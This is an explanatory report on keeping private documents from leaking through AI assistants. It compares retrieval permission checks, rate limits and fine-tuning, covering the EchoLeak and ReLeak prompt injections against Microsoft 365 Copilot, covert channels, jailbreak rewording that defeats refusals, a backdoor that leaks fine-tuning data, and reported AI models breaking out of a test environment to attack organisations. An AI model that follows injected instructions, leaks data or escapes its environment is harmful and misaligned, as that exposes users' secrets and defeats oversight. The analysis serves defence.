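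With 250 queries to a medical store, ALDEN obtained 574 distinct chunks, compared with 445 for the best rival method. The count fell to 450 when ALDEN chose varied topics without estimating the store's contents, and to 461 when it estimated the contents without choosing varied topics. The highest count in any test was 711, on Enron emails. Some totals exceed the number of chunks the system could have put in 250 prompts, so Lyu and colleagues appear to count pieces smaller than a retrieved chunk. Their results therefore show that ALDEN extracts more than its rivals, but not how close it comes to the maximum possible.

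Writing the attack's 250 queries with GPT-4o mini cost about two cents, and running them took less than two hours, at 26 seconds per query. Lyu and colleagues tried four defences, including paraphrasing the query and summarising the documents before the model saw them, but neither of these made much difference. They didn't test a filter that looks for extraction attempts, which would be the obvious defence against an attack that still relies on requests for copies.

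### What changes when the store checks permissions

In all of these experiments, the attacker could search the whole store. None of the seven set-ups included per-user permissions, so the success rates don't apply to a store that has them.

Suppose Chen uses one of these attacks on the lab's 10,000 chunks. If the permission check works, she can extract only the 1,000 she is allowed to read, from documents she could have opened herself. Better steering or a more obedient model wouldn't get her any others, so the protection would hold even against much better attacks.

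The attacks matter when an assistant is allowed to read more than its user. Custom GPTs work this way, since the model can read the maker's files but the person asking can't. Any assistant with a shared account, like Anthropic's data agent, works this way too, so Anthropic's limits on what that account can read are very important. If the account could also read secret files, only the model's instructions and a few filters would protect them, and the experiments show that those are unreliable.

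A research lab may still be tempted to give an assistant wider rights. Chen might want to know whether her tests overlap with Alpha's training data, because an overlap would make the results meaningless. An assistant with access to Alpha's files could tell her without showing her the files. But if a language model reads the files and writes the answer, Chen can try to get more out of it. A fixed program that compares the two sets and returns only yes or no would be safer. Even then, she could learn a good deal by submitting many different tests, so the lab would have to limit how often she could run it.

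A permission check also can't stop an outsider from misusing Ana's access through prompt injection, or stop Ana herself from stealing.

### Bulk copying by people with access

Ana is allowed to read all 10,000 chunks, so she doesn't need to trick the model into revealing them. A useful assistant should quote documents when she asks, because researchers often need the exact text of a method or a piece of code. Filters that block word-for-word answers would hinder honest work and hardly slow her down, since she can also open the originals, so the lab has to look at how much text she takes.

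A rate limit directly restricts Q in the formula for the ceiling. If the lab allows 50 questions a day and each retrieves five chunks, Ana can obtain at most 250 chunks a day. Copying the whole store will take her at least 40 days, and longer if chunks repeat. At the same limit, the 208 to 997 queries that Coşğun and colleagues needed to recover half of a 1,000-document store would take five to 20 days.

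The limit protects a single project much less. If Alpha accounts for 500 chunks, Ben could cover it with 100 well-chosen questions in two days. The limit doesn't protect a short fact at all, because Ben can learn the 30% figure with one question. Rate limits are useful for code, long technical reports and large collections of experimental records, where a thief needs to extract a lot of text.

Limits on the number of questions also fit badly with AI agents. Fifty questions a day may be enough for a person, but an agent working on a long task might need hundreds of searches in an afternoon. A lab could instead limit how many different restricted documents each person and their agents receive in a day, and require approval for more. An agent could then return to the same 20 files all afternoon without exceeding the limit, but not work its way through the archive. The limit should cover direct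 downloads as well as retrieval through the assistant, or Ana will download the documents instead.

Monitoring queries may not reliably catch a patient thief who stays under the limit. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors, one that looked for unusual sequences of queries and one that looked for shifts in meaning. Both caught nearly all the older attacks, with few false alarms. Against IKEA, the better detector caught 24% of cases when set to flag 10% of innocent use, and 3% when set to flag 1%. Suppose a lab checked each of its 1,000 employees' queries once at the more sensitive setting, and one employee was stealing documents this way. The detector would flag about 100 innocent people and have roughly a one-in-four chance of flagging the thief.

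The lab would do better to monitor the audit trail of a store with permissions than the wording of questions. Every efficient attack tries to avoid fetching the same document twice, whereas someone doing ordinary research tends to return to the same few projects. The lab could therefore look for people who retrieve an unusual number of different documents, especially from projects they don't work on. A thief could disguise the pattern by repeating old questions or asking less often, but both would slow the copying. Ben would stand out if he suddenly began to read widely, but Ana would be harder to catch because, as a research director, she has good reasons to look at everything.

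## EchoLeak and other failures of permission checks in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An outsider can exploit Ana's access without an account if her assistant reads messages from strangers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, has had this problem several times. It follows its user's permissions, answering questions from the emails, chats and files that the user may read. But anyone can send the user an email, and if Copilot retrieves that email and follows instructions in it, Copilot acts with the user's access.

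Checking Ana's rights shows whether she may read a file, but not who caused the assistant to look for it or who will see the result.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot to look for flaws of this kind, as Goldman reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). In January 2025 they found one, which they named EchoLeak. It let an outsider steal internal information by sending an employee a single email.

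Security researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, although they did have to use Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker would mention a common topic in the email, such as leave of absence. When the employee later asked Copilot about that topic, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions to put confidential details into a web address in the answer. The employee's program contacted that address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

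The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, meaning all the text it was given to work from. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page, this included the whole chat history, any files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. One email to Ana therefore wouldn't have exposed the lab's whole store, but if she was asking about Alpha at the time, the context would have contained the Alpha passages most relevant to her question.

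Microsoft had given Copilot a filter for hidden instructions and another that removed outside links from its answers, and the program that displayed the answers could load content only from approved sites. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), describes how the attack got past all of these defences. The email was written as an ordinary request to its recipient and didn't mention Copilot or AI. It also included an instruction not to refer to the email in the answer, so the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

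Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers didn't have to install anything. On 11 June 2025 Aim published its findings and Microsoft issued an advisory that rated the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, as critical. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a repair, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to work out which teams should handle a new kind of problem.

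Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak outside research and that no customers were affected. Microsoft runs the servers, so it is in the best position to know. Customers would have struggled to check this because the attack kept the malicious email out of Copilot's answer.

Researchers have since found similar flaws. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported one in June that needed a single click. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks reported in December. Each again began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists three ways data could get out: an image's address, a link to a saved file, and code. Microsoft had documented a block on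 outgoing traffic from the isolated environment, but it failed. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

Microsoft closed each of these routes after researchers reported it, but Gruss had argued in 2025 that the underlying weakness is in how such agents work. These agents process trusted and untrusted text together, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in the text it reads.

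### How a meeting date can disclose revenue

EchoLeak relied on faults in how Microsoft's software handled links. No such fault is needed in the email example from Bhatt and colleagues, in which a proposed meeting on 7 May reveals a revenue of $7 million.

In that example, Bob hides an instruction in an email to Alice, who then asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her mailbox using both her request and Bob's email, so Bob influences what it looks for.

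A meeting date and time can carry only a little information, but that can be enough to leak a short research secret. The hypothetical lab's secret is that Alpha's training mixture is 30% code, and there are only 101 possible whole percentages. A 31-day month with four possible meeting times a day gives 124 combinations, so a proposal to meet "on the 12th at two" could reveal the exact percentage. Stealing a large body of code this way would take an impractical number of meetings.

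An input filter tries to catch the hidden instruction before the model reads it. Bhatt and colleagues point out that Alice's manager might send the same request for the revenue figure quite legitimately, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the request is malicious. Developers can tag outside text with its origin or train the model to ignore instructions in it. These measures help, but they work only some of the time, and an attacker can keep trying. If a filter catches 95% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

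1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

In practice, 19 blocked emails might alert the security team, but the attacker could vary the senders and spread the emails over several months.

An output filter has a different problem, which is that nothing in the draft looks sensitive: it doesn't mention revenue, the project or a sum of money. A filter that blocked the number 7 would also block many harmless replies. Bhatt and colleagues add that such filters typically aren't given the recipient's permissions. A reply that stated the revenue openly would be fine if it went to Alice's finance director.

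Another defence is to set the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text. The CaMeL system derives the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so a retrieved email can't add a step such as "send this file to Bob". Bhatt and colleagues say their attack would still work. Alice did ask for a reply to Bob, so the attack can succeed without changing the plan.

Alice is unlikely to catch the leak by reviewing the message either. She sees a friendly note proposing a plausible date, and would have to remember the revenue figure and suspect that the date encoded it. If she lets the assistant send replies by itself, she doesn't review them at all. Review would have helped even less against EchoLeak, because the data left as soon as the answer appeared on screen.

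The same trick works in a shared document. Bob hides an instruction in the text. When Alice asks her assistant to improve a paragraph, the assistant follows the instruction and adds information from files that only she may read. Bob can then read that information in the revised paragraph.

### Checking everyone who takes part

To prevent such leaks, Bhatt and colleagues would check everyone's rights, not only Alice's. If R(u) is the set of documents that person u may read and P is the set of people taking part, the assistant may use only

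⋂ R(u), for every u in P

This is the set of documents that all of them are allowed to read. For an email, P includes the sender and everyone copied in, and for a shared document, everyone who can open it. The rule matches the one they propose for fine-tuned models. In the 7 May example, Bob isn't allowed to read the revenue file, so the figure never enters the prompt and the model can't encode it, however he words his instruction.

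Consent allows an exception. If the assistant drafts a reply for Alice to review, it may ask her permission to use a document that Bob can't read. If it sends replies without review, it must leave the document out.

To apply the rule to the lab's seven documents, suppose Dev, a university statistician, is helping with Alpha. Of the three Alpha documents, the lab lets him read only the one that describes how the team measures its results. He can't read the handbook or anything from Beta.

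| People taking part | Documents the assistant may use |
|---|---|
| Ana | 7 |
| Ana and Ben | 5 (handbook and Alpha) |
| Ana, Ben and Chen | 2 (handbook) |
| Ben and Dev | 1 (the shared Alpha document) |
| Chen and Dev | none |

Adding a person can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged, and one outsider can reduce it to almost nothing. If Dev emails to ask why Alpha abandoned a promising data source, and the reason is in a memo he can't read, the assistant can't help Ben draft a good answer. It may make a plausible guess from the one shared document and general knowledge, which could be worse than no answer.

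Ben could consent to the use of that memo. Asking for consent would be useful, because Alice would find it very odd to be notified that a reply about a meeting date draws on a revenue file. But Ben might see such a notice every time he writes to Dev, and he would probably stop reading them. His consent would also give the model the relevant passages of the memo. If the reason for dropping the data source and the 30% figure are in the same passage, the draft could disclose both.

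Ben could instead ask the assistant about the memo in a private session and write to Dev himself. This takes more of his time, but it preserves most of the assistant's usefulness and leaves him to decide what Dev should know, as he would have done before the lab had an assistant. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, so the rule reduces usefulness most for the work the lab has delegated most fully.

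EchoLeak exposed a separate weakness in the private session. The victim was asking a question for personal use, and the outsider wasn't an intended recipient. If the system had counted only intended recipients, P would have contained just the victim, and the rule would have allowed every document the victim could read. To stop EchoLeak, the system would also have to count whoever wrote any text it retrieved. Bhatt and colleagues refer to all users "involved in the interaction", which could be read to include those writers, but their examples concern people who receive a message or can read a shared document.

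Reddy and Gujral recommend something close to this stricter version. They would never place emails from outside senders directly alongside the user's internal documents in a prompt. Aim Labs notes that organisations can already configure Copilot to ignore external email. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that such restrictions make Copilot less useful because it may miss relevant information.

The loss could be severe for a research group. Ben might want to know whether the results in Dev's latest email contradict Alpha's earlier experiments, and the assistant can't tell him unless it reads both. Public papers and code raise the same problem because their authors have no right to read any of the lab's files. Under the strict version, an agent that had opened a public paper couldn't consult an internal document in the same session. This would keep it from comparing new publications with unpublished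 results, one of the more valuable things a research agent could do.

A lab could accept a weaker guarantee for this work. It could let an agent read both kinds of text but stop it from contacting websites, sending messages or saving files where outsiders can reach them, and show the answer only to Ben. Hidden instructions might still distort the answer, but the agent couldn't send it to anyone else. The lab would have to find and block every route by which data could leave, which Microsoft has struggled to do. Ben would also have to be careful about pasting sentences from the answer into an email to Dev, since any sentence could contain a coded figure.

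### The emails labelled confidential

A fixed rule avoids the guesswork of filters, but it works only if the software applies it correctly. In early 2026, Copilot broke such a rule even though no attacker or hidden instructions were involved.

Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label an email or file "Confidential" and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which such a policy worked as intended. The site's author sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content, which still confirmed that the message existed.

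The author ran that test after Microsoft fixed the fault. Before then, Copilot Chat had not applied the policy to emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and had summarised labelled messages as if they had no label. Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" and tracked it as CW1226324. Office365ITPros observed that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder before release should have been easy.

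The fault was present by 21 January. Microsoft alerted customers on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, according to The Stack, a technology news site. But Microsoft said only in the alert that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", and few people noticed the alert until a journalist reported the fault two weeks later. On 19 February Microsoft was still waiting for the fix to reach the remaining systems.

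Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see". This is fair, since the user had written the emails, and it makes the fault much less serious than one that let Chen read Ben's mail. But the label is meant to keep the text away from the model, whoever is asking. Once a confidential draft enters a prompt, Copilot can summarise it in another document, and the passage may remain in the transcript. An attack like EchoLeak could also have reached the draft. Aim Labs had listed such labels among the ways organisations could protect themselves, but for at least several weeks they didn't work in those two folders.

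A research lab could catch similar faults sooner by testing the controls every day. It could plant harmless labelled documents, each containing a unique invented phrase, in every folder and project. A program could then ask the assistant about them from accounts that should and shouldn't have access. If an account without access received one of the phrases, the lab would know within a day. The lab could also keep the files for its most sensitive projects out of the assistant's index. Microsoft offers a setting that hides whole document sites from Copilot, and Office365ITPros recommends using it together with the labels.

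### Agents that attack the controls

A permission check also protects documents only if the agent can't break into the system that performs it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). By the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026).

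After the Hugging Face attack, Nealon, in *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, advised companies to examine their agents' permissions and the technical limits on those agents. For the hypothetical lab, this would mean running the document store and its permission checks on machines that the agents can't log in to or modify, and giving each agent a credential that covers only its current task and soon expires. An agent with Ana's full access all day can read all seven documents without breaking into anything.

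## The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data

The US Department of Defense has considered training secrets into a model's weights, an approach OpenAI avoided with its data agent. MIT Technology Review reported the plan in March 2026, citing a defence official. Language models on the Pentagon's classified networks were already using secret documents to answer questions, but had not been trained on them.

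The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that a copy of a commercial model would be trained on classified data inside a data centre accredited for such work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon would test how well models perform when trained on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could later become part of a model.

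The published accounts don't specify who would own the trained weights, which would carry some of the data's content. They also don't specify whether the whole department would share one model or each group would have its own.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced since then that any such training has begun. In May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. Its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers deployment and doesn't mention training. In August the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials describe these models as tailored to the military, but the platform handles only unclassified data, so their release isn't evidence that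 the plan has gone ahead.

The US nuclear weapons laboratories have been more open about wanting to train models on classified data. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have built a prototype federated model, according to Sandia Lab News. In the usual form of federated learning, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the weights, which a central program merges. The documents stay where they are, but the merged model can still contain what it learned at all three sites. Si Hammond, a program director, said that the agency in charge of the laboratories would need an "enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets".

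### The case for training

Much of the information intelligence analysts need has never been public. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* argues that a model trained on classified data could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events known only to the government. Hammond also cites accuracy as the reason for training on the laboratories' data.

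As with a research lab's know-how, training might help a model recognise a pattern that runs through thousands of reports. The advantage could be larger for images, because a model that has seen few pictures from a particular sensor may not learn to interpret them from five examples in a prompt.

Neither Engadget nor Sandia Lab News gives measurements to support the claim. The Pentagon's unclassified trials could provide some, but only if they compare the trained model with one that hasn't been trained on the material but can search it. Success with satellite images also wouldn't show that training helps a model reason about written intelligence.

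Training also has a drawback for a customer that keeps changing models. The Pentagon relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for classified work until a dispute over limits on military use. By September it had moved about 90% of that work to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, the department's technology chief (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael wants several suppliers because the leading model may change every month. OpenAI's data agent could change models without retraining, but if the Pentagon had trained Claude on its secrets, it would have had to repeat the training on each replacement or do without what Claude had learned.

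### One model and many compartments

The plan would protect classified data from outsiders by keeping the trained model on secret networks. This does little to protect the data from the Pentagon's own staff, most of whom aren't supposed to see most of its secrets. Intelligence agencies divide their information into compartments, and even a person with a high clearance can't see the information in a compartment without a need to know it.

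In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond says that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". In his example, an analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. But that analyst could ask a model trained on everything for the real names of the agency's sources in Asia.

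Raymond now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems and sells to the government, so he profits if agencies choose retrieval. But people without that interest have made the same objection. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that a single model used across the department could give people information above their clearance. Emily Harding, also a former CIA analyst, researches defence technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She described the problem to German as a "Catch-22", because a model that has learned enough to be useful also "knows too much".

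The Pentagon could train separate models, but the number grows quickly. If an agency has ten compartments and people may hold any combination of them, there are

2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

possible combinations. A model for each would give everyone the benefit of all the material they may read. In practice staff hold far fewer combinations, but the agency would still need to retrain several models whenever it changed one compartment's documents. Ten models, one for each compartment, would be much cheaper, but an analyst cleared for both Iraq and Iran would then have to consult two models, neither of which had learned how the two subjects connect. A single model would be safe for everyone only if the agency trained it on material that everyone may read, as Bhatt and colleagues' rule requires. Modules that an operator can switch off for each user offer a possible compromise, which a later section examines.

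### The retrieval systems already in use

Government agencies already use commercial models with secret documents by storing the documents separately from the model. In German's account, an analyst who covers Iraq asks an assistant how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a secure library that holds only documents relevant to her work, and a commercial model on secure servers uses the results to write an answer. Such systems often delete the question and answer at the end of the session, so neither remains for later training.

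If she asks about Chinese weapons, the search returns no secret reports, just as Chen's search returned nothing from Alpha. This arrangement uses separate libraries, whereas OpenAI keeps one document service and checks each file's permissions. Separation makes a mistaken permission less damaging, because a faulty check in the Iraq library can't expose a China report stored elsewhere. But when a report shared by two groups changes, staff have to update every copy.

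Deleting sessions leaves less data to steal, but it can also erase the audit trail. An agency should therefore keep a separate, protected log of the documents retrieved, even if it deletes the answers.

Retrieval has spread unevenly. In April, GenAI.mil couldn't search secure databases outside the platform, although companies such as Ask Sage and Palantir offered systems that could. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Los Alamos's own tool for searching classified documents. The laboratory has accumulated millions of documents about nuclear weapons since the 1940s, so good search alone would save its staff a lot of time.

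All these systems depend on correct classification. In October the Pentagon announced a pilot program that will use AI to manage classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the AI classifies a report too low, a retrieval system may show the report to the wrong people until someone corrects the label. A model trained on the report before the correction would need retraining.

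### How much users can extract from trained weights

The objection assumes that a user can extract secrets from a model trained on them. Researchers usually test this by giving a model the opening of a document from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, did this with models of different sizes trained on the same public text. With each tenfold increase in size, the share of test passages that a model could complete rose by about 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original text and 65% when given 450.

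These figures come from models' original training and from a sample that included many repeated passages, so they don't predict whether a model would memorise a report it sees once during fine-tuning. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights and measured word-for-word memorisation throughout. It rose sharply during the first few passes over the data, often well before the model reached its best performance, so a developer who trains until the model is most useful may already have made it memorise a good deal. Their modified training method reduced memorisation by up to 40%, which helps but doesn't guarantee that a model won't memorise a report.

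Repetition makes the problem much worse. In *Assessing and Mitigating Data Memorization Risks in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) found that fine-tuning on repeated sensitive data raised the leakage rate from 0–5% to 60–75%. This is close to a worst case, because they used fairly small models and repeated the data deliberately. But intelligence files also contain repeated information. An important source's report may appear in a daily summary, a briefing and several later assessments, so the model would train on its content many times even if developers removed exact duplicates.

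The result also depends on how many times an attacker may try. Many tests take only the model's most likely continuation, although a model normally picks among likely tokens at random and can give a different answer each time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction*, therefore calculate the chance that a passage appears at least once in n attempts:

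1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the probability that the model produces the whole passage in one attempt.

| Chance per attempt (q) | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

A program that queries the model all night may therefore extract a passage that a single test would almost certainly miss. The probability q is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 99%, it reproduces the passage in about 60% of attempts, but at 90% per token it does so in only about 0.5%. Long passages are safe unless the model has learned them very well. A short fact is much less safe, because it may depend on a single token. If training has raised the probability of the hypothetical lab's "30" to 50%, Chen can ask a hundred times and see that one number keeps coming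 up. This helps her tell the real figure from a guess, though a model can be consistently wrong.

A supplier could also tamper with the model before delivering it. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that a model's maker can train into it before release. After a customer fine-tunes the model on private data, the maker can send it a special instruction that makes it repeat questions from that data. In a test with 5,000 training examples, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of the questions exactly, and 94.9% under more favourable conditions. The maker would have to query the fine-tuned model, which would be difficult on an isolated military network. However, an employee who knew the instruction could still use it, and a compartment's access list wouldn't prevent this.

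### Comparing a store with weights

Retrieval stores can leak more readily than weights when neither has a permission check, because the search puts the exact text in the model's prompt. *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of privacy in retrieval systems, found that attackers could get a model to repeat private records from its store. But it also found that adding retrieved text to the prompt made a model reveal much less of its training data, probably because the model drew on the retrieved text instead.

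The study doesn't show which design is safer for a given document, because it didn't test the same attack on the same records in a retrieval store and in a fine-tuned model. The training data targeted in the study came from the model's original training. Leakage fell because ordinary retrieved text was in the prompt, and an attacker who controls the system could remove that text.

The first Harry Potter novel allows a rough comparison between extracting text from a model's files and from its training. Qi, Zhang and colleagues recovered 41.73% of the novel from a custom GPT's files with 100 queries. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of it almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no copy to retrieve and so must have learned the text in training. The novel is unusual, however, in how often it is copied and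 quoted online, so a report that appears once in the Pentagon's training data would be much harder to recover.

Most individual documents are probably less likely to leak from a model's weights than from a store without permission checks. With a working check, the store is safer, because the Iraq analyst's chance of extracting a China report falls to zero, which the agency can't achieve with trained weights.

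### Why a refusal isn't an access check

Training the model to refuse questions about compartments that the user can't enter could be an unreliable solution, as an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues shows. They gave four commercial models the opening words of books and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with ordinary requests, and the researchers recovered 76.8% and 70.3% of the Harry Potter novel from them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked, then repeatedly asked the model to go on. Claude produced nearly the whole book. GPT-4.1 needed far more attempts and eventually refused to continue, after the researchers had recovered only 4%.

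GPT-4.1's result shows that training a model to refuse can make extraction considerably harder. But Claude had also refused, and an observer could not have judged from its refusals how much of the book it could reproduce. A refusal is text that the model has learned to produce in response to certain requests, and its weights still contain the information it withholds. Someone who rewords the request may get a different response.

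With retrieval, the system checks access before the model sees a document, so the wording of the question doesn't matter. A model already trained on the secrets can only use the text in its prompt to determine what a user may see. The prompt could state the user's clearances, but the model would also need a record of which compartment each fact came from, and training doesn't keep one. If the same fact appeared in both an open newspaper and a secret report, there may be no correct rule for whether to reveal it.

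The Pentagon may also be reluctant to accept frequent refusals. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported that documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit include a contract clause asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that it had rejected the clause and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Even if the clause was only a draft, it shows what the department wanted. A developer could try to train a model that seldom refuses military requests but strictly refuses to reveal information across compartments, but any mistake would either obstruct the mission or reveal a secret.

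In the AFCEA commentary *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, who manages a US Army program for classified communications, proposes combining training and retrieval. The developer would first train the model on unclassified military text, then on classified documents, and then with corrections from cleared analysts. The model would have to find and cite documents that contained the answer to a question instead of answering from memory.

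Citations would help an analyst catch invented claims, and training might help the model interpret the documents it retrieves. But the secrets would still be in the weights. A model instructed not to answer from memory may do so anyway, and software that blocks answers without citations can't verify that every sentence came from the cited documents. An answer about Iraq could cite three reports the analyst is permitted to see and include a detail the model learned from a fourth that is off limits. Stackpole relies on the isolated network and the choice of training data, which protect against outsiders but not against a colleague in another compartment.

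### What a thief would get

Permission checks and refusals offer no protection if a thief copies the underlying files. In Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, Congress calls for a security framework proportionate to the harm that could follow if someone stole or tampered with the military's AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*). Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* reports that the framework covers model weights and the data used to develop them, so a trained model and its source documents would both fall under it.

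A document store can be easier to steal than a model's weights. Ten million documents of 3,000 words each take up about 180 gigabytes as plain text, at six bytes per word. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, or 11 times as much. A limit on how much data can leave the network would therefore slow theft of the weights more than theft of the text.

The stolen document store would also be more useful than stolen weights for most kinds of spying. A foreign intelligence service could immediately search the store for names, dates and places, and could judge from a document's format and markings whether it was genuine. The weights hold the same information less precisely, so a service that relied on them could act on a false name.

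A thief who has the weights can query the model without rate limits or monitoring. The thief can also train it further until it stops refusing, and can read exact token probabilities instead of estimating them from repeated answers. If the thief can also run the original commercial model, any answer that is much more likely in the military version is a promising clue to what the classified documents contained. The thief could also immediately use any skill the model had gained from training, such as recognising certain vehicles in radar images, which may be worth more than any one report.

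The Pentagon would find it easier to assess the damage from a stolen document store than from stolen model weights. Investigators could list every document in the store, warn the people named and change the plans described. If the weights were stolen, they would have a list of the training documents but wouldn't know which ones the thief could recover, so they would have to treat every source named in the training documents as exposed.

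An agency can also divide a retrieval store by compartment and encrypt each part with a different key, so that a thief who gets the Iraq key can't read the China documents. The embeddings need encryption too, because text can be recovered from them. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) reports reconstructing 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings alone. An ordinary fine-tuned model isn't divided this way, so anyone who can run it has access to what it learned from every compartment.

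The difference would matter most where the military runs a model away from its main data centres. A ship that may lose its connection could carry a general model and a small library for its current mission. If the model had been trained on the whole department's secrets, the capture of any ship carrying it would put all of them at risk.

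## Copilot Tuning: fine-tuned models that inherit document permissions

Microsoft sells Copilot Tuning, which trains models on internal documents without exposing them to staff who aren't allowed to read them. It applies the strict rule from Bhatt and colleagues, under which a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data. At the Pentagon, this rule would prevent the leaks between compartments that critics feared, but only by ruling out a single model trained on everything.

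*Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning* (Chandra, 2025) announced the product in May 2025. Chandra, a Microsoft vice-president, also co-wrote the paper, so the paper partly argues for something Microsoft sells. However, its central argument is short enough to check.

### Why the rule prevents leaks

A fine-tuned model is the product of a base model and some training documents. If M₀ is the base model, D the set of documents and T the training procedure, then the fine-tuned model is

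M = T(M₀, D)

Suppose M₀ contains none of the lab's secrets and Ben may read everything in D. Given enough time and computers, he could produce an equivalent of M from material already open to him. Training also involves random choices, but those contain no secrets. The model's answers therefore can't give him unauthorised information, whether they quote a memo, paraphrase it or combine it with another.

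This guarantee doesn't depend on how much the model has memorised or how many times Ben queries it. Extraction rates, which are hard to predict for a model like the Pentagon's, don't matter here because everyone who can query the model is allowed to read the original documents.

The guarantee holds only if the access lists are correct. If someone shared an Alpha memo with the whole staff by mistake, the software would train everyone's model on it, including Chen's. Bhatt and colleagues leave detecting such mistakes to future work.

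They also assume a public base model. An AI company would probably prefer to start from its own unreleased model, and if that model had learned from internal documents, the company would have to count those documents as part of D. Suppose the lab trains a model on Alpha and then trains it further on Beta for Chen. She is allowed to read all of Beta, but the model still contains what it learned from Alpha.

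The proof covers only documents whose permissions the system has recorded, so anything else that goes into training needs the same scrutiny. For example, if Ben corrects a sample answer by typing in the 30% figure, his correction becomes training data without an access list.

### Choosing who shares a model

The rule determines who may use a given model, but not which models are worth training. To work that out, Bhatt and colleagues represent the access lists as a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of point and lines that only join points of different kinds. One kind of point stands for documents and the other for people or groups of people. A line joins a person to each document they may read.

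A biclique is a set of people and documents in which every person has a line to every document. In the hypothetical lab, Ana and Ben form a biclique with the handbook and the Alpha documents. Adding a Beta document would break the biclique, because Ben has no line to that document.

The paper's theorem is that an organisation can train a model on the documents in any biclique and give it to everyone in that biclique without breaking the rule. This follows directly from the definition. The graph is useful because it lets software compare possible models by counting lines. A biclique with p people and d documents has p × d lines, one for each permitted pairing of a person with a document.

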